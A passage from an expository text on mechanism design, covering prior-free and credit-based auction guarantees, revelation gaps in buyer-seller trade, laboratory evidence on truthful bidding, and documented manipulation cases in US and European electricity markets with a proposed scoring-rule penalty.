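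These guarantees extend to many periods, which makes them stronger in one respect than those of the dynamic pivot mechanism. For that mechanism, Csóka and co-authors constructed a setting where repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies removes every efficient outcome, including honest reporting. But the guarantees hold only on average, before a participant learns her type, so an honest participant can still lose on a particular occasion. As before, the organiser has to know the type distributions at the start.

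### Floors without known distributions

Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, removes the last requirement by using lower floors. Bidders first report their type distributions and later their values, as in the two-stage model. With $n$ bidders, the floor for a bidder with distribution $D$ is her expected gain if every bidder had distribution $D$ and the item went to whoever valued it most, which is $1/n$ of the expected highest of $n$ independent draws from $D$.

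In his example with three bidders, the first bidder's value is uniform between 2 and 14, the second's is uniform between 5 and 11, and the third's is always 8. The average highest of three draws from the first distribution is 11, so the first bidder's floor is $11/3\approx3.67$. The others' floors are $9.5/3\approx3.17$ and $8/3\approx2.67$. The floors add up to 9.5, while always giving the item to the bidder who values it most would yield 9.94 on average. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least about 96% of the highest possible welfare.

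The organiser can always meet such floors. Suppose she gives the item to the bidder whose value is at the highest percentile of that bidder's own distribution. A bidder at the 90th percentile then beats two rivals with probability $0.9^2$, the same as if their values came from her distribution. This rule gives every bidder exactly her floor, and the efficient rule produces at least as much in total.

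Csóka stresses that the result does not predict honest reporting. Bidders may lie if that gets them more than the floor, but no equilibrium gives them less. The guarantee holds even when nobody knows which equilibrium the bidders will play.

A version for repeated decisions works without money but needs many rounds. The first bidder in the example can secure about 3.67 per round in the long run, but Csóka's bound guarantees only 2.72 per round over 10,000 rounds. He notes that the error term could be improved.

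### Repeated auctions with credits

A simpler mechanism can guarantee the same floors when users, such as research teams with a shared microscope, don't pay money for the resource they share. Each team starts with some credits and bids some of them every day. The highest bidder gets the microscope and loses the credits it bid. Credits have no other use, so bidding more today means having less priority later.

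In *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, Csóka (2026) proves that a team with a share $\alpha$ of the credits can secure, per day and in the long run, an average of almost

$$\phi(\alpha,D)=\int_0^1 Q_D(u)\,u^{1/\alpha-1}\,du,$$

where $Q_D(u)$ is the value at percentile $u$ of the team's distribution $D$. With equal shares, this is the same floor as before. The team has to know its own distribution to choose its bids, but it never reports it. The other teams may share information and coordinate their bids against it.

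Suppose four teams have equal credits, and one of them needs the microscope on only one day in ten, when it is worth 100 to that team. Under a fixed rotation, the team would get the microscope on a quarter of those days and gain 2.5 a day on average. With credits, it can save for the days it needs the microscope, so its average gain is at least $25\times(1-0.9^4)\approx8.6$ a day.

Every equilibrium gives each team at least its floor in the long run. Csóka combines this with a separate theorem that no way of allocating the resource can give *every* team more than 1.283 times its floor, so no alternative could raise everyone's gain by more than 28.3%. This is not a bound on total welfare, because without money there is no common unit for adding up the teams' values. The result is asymptotic, with a shortfall that can grow with the square root of the number of days, and it assumes that values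 are independent across teams and days.

### When insisting on truthfulness costs welfare

An organiser who does not know the type distributions cannot use the revelation principle to turn every equilibrium into a truthful one. She may therefore be able to guarantee less welfare if she uses only truthful mechanisms. Hartline calls this loss, as a share of the best possible guarantee, the *revelation gap*.

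The gap can be total when a buyer and a seller trade one item. In the *random-proposer mechanism*, a coin toss decides which of them makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer does not reveal her true value. For example, if the seller's cost is uniform between 0 and 1, a proposing buyer who values the item at $v$ offers $v/2$. If the buyer's value is also uniform between 0 and 1, the mechanism produces an expected gain from trade of $1/8$. That is 75% of the highest possible gain, and 89% of what Myerson and Satterthwaite's best rule achieves without a subsidy.

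For any independent distributions, the random-proposer mechanism achieves at least half the gains of the best mechanism that an organiser who knew the distributions could run without a subsidy. No voluntary mechanism without a subsidy can give a trader a higher expected gain than making the offer herself, so each trader, when proposing, gets at least what she would get in the best mechanism. Each proposes half the time, so together they get at least half of that mechanism's total gains. The guaranteed fraction of all gains from efficient trade is somewhere between 37% and 46%.

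If the organiser does not know the distributions of the traders' values, no truthful mechanism can guarantee any positive fraction of the gains from trade. Truthful reporting must then be best under every possible distribution, including those in which the other trader's value is certain, so it must be a best reply to every possible report. For the same reason, the participation and budget constraints must hold in every outcome.

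Suppose such a mechanism lets the traders trade with probability at least $\rho>0$ whenever the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the seller's cost $c$, and consider a pair who trade with probability exactly $\rho$. If the buyer claimed a value just above $c$, she would still trade with probability at least $\rho$, and would pay hardly more than $c$ when she did. To keep her honest, the mechanism must therefore give her an expected gain of at least $\rho(v-c)$. The seller could claim a cost just below $v$, so he must gain at least as much. Together they must gain at least $2\rho(v-c)$, but their trade produces an expected gain of only $\rho(v-c)$.

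Posting a price without knowing the market can prevent worthwhile trades. If the organiser posts 50, a buyer who values the item at 40 and a seller with a cost of 30 will not trade. Drawing the price at random does not solve this, because the price may almost never fall between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The 73.8% guarantee for posted prices applies to total welfare, and only when the price is chosen with knowledge of the distributions.

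In the random-proposer mechanism, the traders have to know each other's distributions to make their best offers, so the need for this knowledge moves from the organiser to them. If the traders have it, the organiser could in theory ask both for the distributions, compare their answers and come close to the best mechanism. Hartline regards such schemes as a weakness of the model rather than a practical solution.

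Other revelation gaps are smaller or less certain. When bidders have equal, publicly known budgets, an auction in which everyone, including the losers, pays their bid achieves the highest welfare possible without subsidies for a certain class of distributions. The best truthful mechanism that doesn't use the distribution guarantees between 37% and 99% of that welfare, so the revelation gap is between 1% and 63%.

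## How bidders behave in laboratories and electricity markets

Even when bidding truthfully is a bidder's best reply, she may not realise it. Experimenters can test this directly by assigning each subject a value and comparing it with her bid. *Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) cites several experiments in which very few subjects revealed their true values, although doing so was a dominant strategy. Some used second-price auctions and others used the VCG mechanism for public projects.

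### Sealed bids and rising prices

In August 2015, 144 students at Ohio State University bid for money prizes in groups of four. Each student's value for a prize was the sum of a random amount between $10 and $110, which was the same for the whole group, and another between $0 and $20, drawn separately for each student. Students knew only their totals. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of an ascending auction, in which a price rises on a screen until only one bidder is left.

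All groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version of their auction. To win, the highest bidder now had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to 3 dollars, and the winner paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. Bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy. The table shows the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully.

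| Auction | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | 8.04 | 4.99 |
| Ascending price | 3.19 | 1.77 |
| Sealed bids, unfamiliar version | 3.99 | 3.69 |
| Ascending price, unfamiliar version | 1.83 | 1.29 |

With truthful bids, the winner of a standard auction would gain about 4 dollars on average, and the errors under sealed bids were larger than that. But an error in the price only moves money between the winner and the seller. Welfare falls if the prize goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most, and price errors don't show how often that happened. Each such misallocation lost at most 20 dollars, because values within a group never differed by more than that.

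One explanation for the difference is that the ascending auction makes the best strategy easier to recognise. Suppose Anna's value is 100 and the price has reached 60. If she leaves, she gains nothing, and if she stays, planning to leave at 100, she gains nothing at worst. She can see that staying is the better choice without thinking about her rivals. With sealed bids, a bid of 110 might win at a price of 50, while a truthful bid of 100 might lose. To see that 110 is never better, she has to compare the two bids for each bid her rivals might make.

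Economists call a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, wherever a bidder could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing.

The students also divided four cash prizes, either by taking turns picking or by submitting ranked lists from which a computer picked for them in order of priority. A student with a list only had to rank the prizes by their dollar value, which everyone could see, but 36% of the games with lists ended differently than they would have with truthful lists, compared with 7% of the games in which students took turns. In a later version with 404 subjects, a single round and prizes twelve times as large, the figures were 40% and 8%.

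Students who submitted a wrong list in the later version lost 2.30 dollars on average. Their groups lost nothing in total, because each prize was worth the same to everybody, so a mistake only changed who got it.

A replication of the auction experiment added three intermediate formats to find out which feature of the ascending auction helps people bid accurately. Bidding while the price rises is the feature that makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, but the replication found no significant effect from it. Seeing the price rise and learning that rivals have dropped out are more likely reasons. The evidence that people bid more accurately in ascending auctions is therefore stronger than the evidence that obvious dominance is the cause.

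The experiments also show a practical limit of the revelation principle. Turning an ascending auction into a direct mechanism produces a sealed second-price auction, which has the same truthful outcome but which people play less well. However, using only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can reduce welfare, because some efficient decision rules have no such mechanism. When several items are for sale, there may be no efficient obviously strategy-proof mechanism even if each item's value to a bidder doesn't depend on what else she gets. If items are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism still achieves at least half of the highest expected welfare.

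### Truthful mechanisms with and without bad equilibria

Saijo and his co-authors suggest that subjects may also misreport because many truthful mechanisms have other equilibria with false reports, as when Ben bids 150 and Anna bids 0 in the second-price auction.

Their remedy, *secure implementation*, requires every Nash equilibrium of the mechanism, as well as every equilibrium in dominant strategies, to produce the intended outcome. Few mechanisms meet this condition, but VCG payments can do so when people choose a point on a scale. Suppose Anna wants an office at 18 degrees and Ben wants it at 22, and each loses the square of the difference from the ideal temperature. The efficient temperature is the average of the two ideals. Each pays the loss that the other would report at the chosen temperature $T$. If Ben reports $b$, Anna's total loss is

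$$(T-18)^2+(T-b)^2.$$

Her total loss is smallest at $T=(18+b)/2$, which she gets only by reporting 18. If Ben is truthful and she reports 16 instead, the temperature falls from 20 to 19 and her total loss rises from 8 to 10. Any false report increases her loss, whatever Ben reports, so the only equilibrium is for both to report truthfully. In a second-price auction, by contrast, many false bids leave the bidder no worse off, because they change neither whether she wins nor what she pays.

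The three researchers helped run an experiment that compared these two kinds of mechanism. To avoid confusing subjects with complicated rules, the experimenters put them in pairs and showed them only payoff tables. Even with this simplification, subjects played their dominant strategy clearly more often in the mechanism with a single equilibrium.

However, bidders do not automatically find collusive equilibria. In another experiment with the VCG mechanism for public decisions, some subjects shared an interest, knew everyone's preferences and had a simple way to collude. They rarely did so until the experimenters let them talk to one another.

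### From the laboratory to markets with several stages

Few laboratory experiments have tested VCG payments over several stages. Sealed-bid experiments give little reason to expect such payments to work well with inexperienced bidders. In the dynamic pivot mechanism, for example, a bidder has to rely on the other bidders' honesty and on the organiser's probabilities, which she doesn't have to do in a second-price auction.

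The ten-round auctions were not quite single-stage either, because the same four students met in every round. Truthful bidding was not strictly a dominant strategy over the whole sequence, since a rival could have planned to punish it in a later round. Treating false bids as mistakes assumes that the students considered each round on its own.

Electricity markets show how experienced bidders behave when large sums are at stake, although most of these markets don't use the multi-stage payments that theorists have designed. Outsiders usually cannot observe a firm's true costs, so a bidder's earnings are much easier to determine than the welfare lost.

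### Low offers and make-whole payments

When US market operators schedule a plant, they often guarantee that its income will cover its declared costs. If market prices are too low to cover those costs, the operator makes up the difference with a *make-whole payment*. This protects owners from losing money when a plant has to keep running through hours with low prices.

A simplified example shows how an owner can exploit the promise. Suppose an operator chooses plants by their energy offers but calculates make-whole payments from separately declared costs. An old plant's true cost is 60 per unit of power, and the market price is 35. The day before delivery, the owner offers 100 units at −30 each, so the operator schedules the plant. The owner also declares a cost of 90 per unit. After delivery, the owner receives 3,500 from the market and a make-whole payment of 5,500.

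The owner's profit is $9{,}000-6{,}000=3{,}000$. If the plant displaces power that would have cost 35 per unit, society loses $100\times(60-35)=2{,}500$. The make-whole payment is the sum of the two, so an investigator who knows only the payment can't tell how much of it was profit and how much was waste.

In July 2013, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay 410 million dollars, including a 285 million penalty and 125 million in returned profit, to settle an investigation by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Commission's investigators identified twelve bidding strategies that the subsidiary used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. They concluded that its bids forced grid operators to pay premium rates outside the market for plants that were usually too expensive to run.

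Some of the strategies used very low offers the day before to get the plants scheduled, then made money when the operators settled accounts after delivery. The company accepted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied a violation. The 125 million dollars measures the company's gain but doesn't show how much extra fuel the plants burned or what cheaper power they displaced.

### A paper mill's baseline

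Demand-response programmes measure how far a customer cuts its electricity use below its *baseline*, the amount it would normally use. Satchidanandan and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 2.7 million US customers are in programmes that pay for such reductions. Even if nobody cheats, an operator may overestimate a baseline and pay for a reduction that did not happen, or underestimate it and pay too little for a real one.

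Suppose a mill uses 100 units of power an hour, generates 80 itself and buys the other 20. While the operator measures its baseline, the mill generates only 30 and buys 70. When it then returns to normal and buys 20 again, it appears to have cut its purchases by 50 units. At 100 per unit, it earns 5,000 an hour for running as it normally does.

The Commission described a scheme of this kind at Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine that joined a New England programme in 2007. The mill sent a misleading signal by buying unusually large amounts of electricity during the measuring period, before it had sold any reductions. It profited later, when it offered reductions a day ahead and collected payment for them. In 2013 the company agreed to pay a penalty of 10 million dollars and give up about 2.8 million dollars in programme payments.

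As in the JPMorgan case, the sums measure what the company received, not the welfare loss. The payments are transfers from other customers. The welfare loss would include the extra cost of buying power instead of generating it during the measuring period, and the cost of replacing any reduction the operator had counted on.

### Increase-decrease bidding

Sometimes the second stage rewards false offers in the first. Many electricity markets set one price for a whole zone, as if power could flow freely within it. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator corrects it through *redispatch*, paying some plants to produce more and letting others buy back part of what they sold.

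Suppose all 220 units of demand are in the south, and the line from the north can carry only 100 units. Many small owners run the following plants.

| Plants | Capacity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| North, cheap | 150 | 20 |
| North, expensive | 50 | 50 |
| South, cheap | 100 | 40 |
| South, expensive | 100 | 60 |

If all offers are true, the zonal market schedules 150 units from the north and 70 from the south, at a price of 40. The operator must then move 50 units of production from north to south. Suppose redispatch also has a single price in each region, set by the last plant needed. Northern plants then buy back power at 20, and southern plants sell extra power at 60.

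An owner who expects these prices has a reason to misstate her costs the day before. The owner of an expensive northern plant can offer below 40, sell a unit at 40 and buy it back at 20, gaining 20 without producing anything. The owner of a cheap southern plant can ask for 60, sell nothing the day before and then sell at 60 in redispatch. Neither owner needs to be large enough to affect prices.

If all owners do this, the northern plants sell all 200 units and southern plants supply another 20, which raises the zonal price to 60. The operator has to move 100 units instead of 50. Consumers pay $220\times60=13{,}200$ in the zonal market and another $100\times(60-20)=4{,}000$ for redispatch. With true offers, they would have paid 8,800 in the market and 2,000 for redispatch, so their total bill rises by 6,400.

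Redispatch restores the cheapest schedule that the line allows, so actual production is the same in both cases and costs 7,200. The entire 6,400 is therefore a transfer to plant owners. Welfare falls if plants cannot adjust in time, or if the extra profits encourage investors to build plants that would make money only by being paid not to run.

### Buyers who also own balancing plants

Buyers can exploit the second stage too. Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, study *prosumers*, their term for firms that buy electricity a day ahead and also own plants that sell power in real time. A prosumer that reports too little demand creates a shortage the next day, which can raise the price its own plants receive.

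Suppose the day-ahead price is 40 and the prosumer owns a plant that can produce 100 units the next day at 50 each. The next plant costs 200 per unit. If the prosumer reports honestly, the market will be 95 units short, the real-time price will be 50 and its plant will make no profit. If it leaves 10 units of demand out of its report, the shortage rises to 105 and the price to 200. Its plant then earns $100\times150=15{,}000$, while buying the 10 unreported units in real time costs an extra $10\times160=1{,}600$, so it gains 13,400.

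The other buyers pay 150 more for each of the 95 units they are short, or 14,250 in total. Welfare therefore falls by only $14{,}250-13{,}400=850$, the extra cost of producing more of the power at short notice. A very profitable manipulation can cost other buyers a lot of money even if it wastes relatively little.

Koumpis and colleagues prove that buyers without such plants have little reason to under-report in a large market, provided real-time power costs at least as much on average as day-ahead power. Such a buyer gains only by moving the day-ahead price, and with $n$ buyers the most it can gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A prosumer's gain need not shrink, because it depends on the real-time plants and on who owns them. The theorem shows that prosumers who gain from under-reporting can exist in a market of any size. A prosumer gains only if its plant's extra profit exceeds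 what it pays for the missing power. In their simulation, the gain levelled off at about 50 dollars an hour, or 1% of what the prosumer earned by reporting truthfully.

The proposed remedy uses a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades forecasts so that a forecaster does best by stating her true probabilities. The market operator knows all the reports and total consumption, but not how much each buyer consumed. It makes two forecasts of the real-time shortage from past data, one using everyone's reports and one leaving out buyer $i$'s. It scores both against the ideal outcome, a shortage in the lowest range. If including the buyer's report makes the score worse, the buyer pays a penalty based on the difference.

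A parameter $\mu$ sets how steeply the penalty rises. A prosumer's gain from lying is then at most

$$\varepsilon_n+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\mu},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the small gain open to any buyer and $w$ lists the profits the prosumer's plants would make at different levels of shortage. The proof assumes that an under-report moves the forecast further from the ideal than the true report does. Raising $\mu$ reduces the gain from lying, but it also raises the limit on what an honest buyer with unusual demand may have to pay. In the simulation, $\mu=150$ removed the gain from under-reporting and cost an honest prosumer at most about 25 dollars an hour, or 0.5% of its earnings.

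The operator must also estimate how much everyone except buyer $i$ consumed. It uses $(n-1)/n$ of the total, which is accurate only if buyers are of similar size.

The evidence that real prosumers behave this way is weaker than the theory. In data from three European countries, Koumpis and colleagues find that day-ahead purchases were persistently lower than actual consumption, especially in the evening and overnight. They argue that forecasting errors would not be so one-sided. But buyers can adjust their positions in an intraday market, which the model does not include, so a low day-ahead purchase is not necessarily a false report.

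They then test the penalty on Greek data, treating low-, medium- and high-voltage customers as three players. They keep only days on which reported demand did not exceed consumption, and look for true demands, plant ownership and plant capacities that would make the reports roughly optimal. The fitted demands must add up to actual consumption, so the procedure treats the whole gap between reported demand and consumption as deliberate, including any honest forecasting error. The test shows how strategic players would respond to the penalty, but not whether the Greek buyers were strategic.

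In this fitted market, the penalty reduces the average real-time shortage from 614 to 24 megawatt-hours and the real-time price from 200 to 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, while the day-ahead price stays at 80. Excluding penalty payments, these averages imply that buyers would pay roughly 75,000 dollars less per hour. Part of that would be a real saving from using fewer expensive plants, and the rest would be profit that plant owners no longer receive. Koumpis and colleagues do not report the split, so the gain in welfare is unknown.
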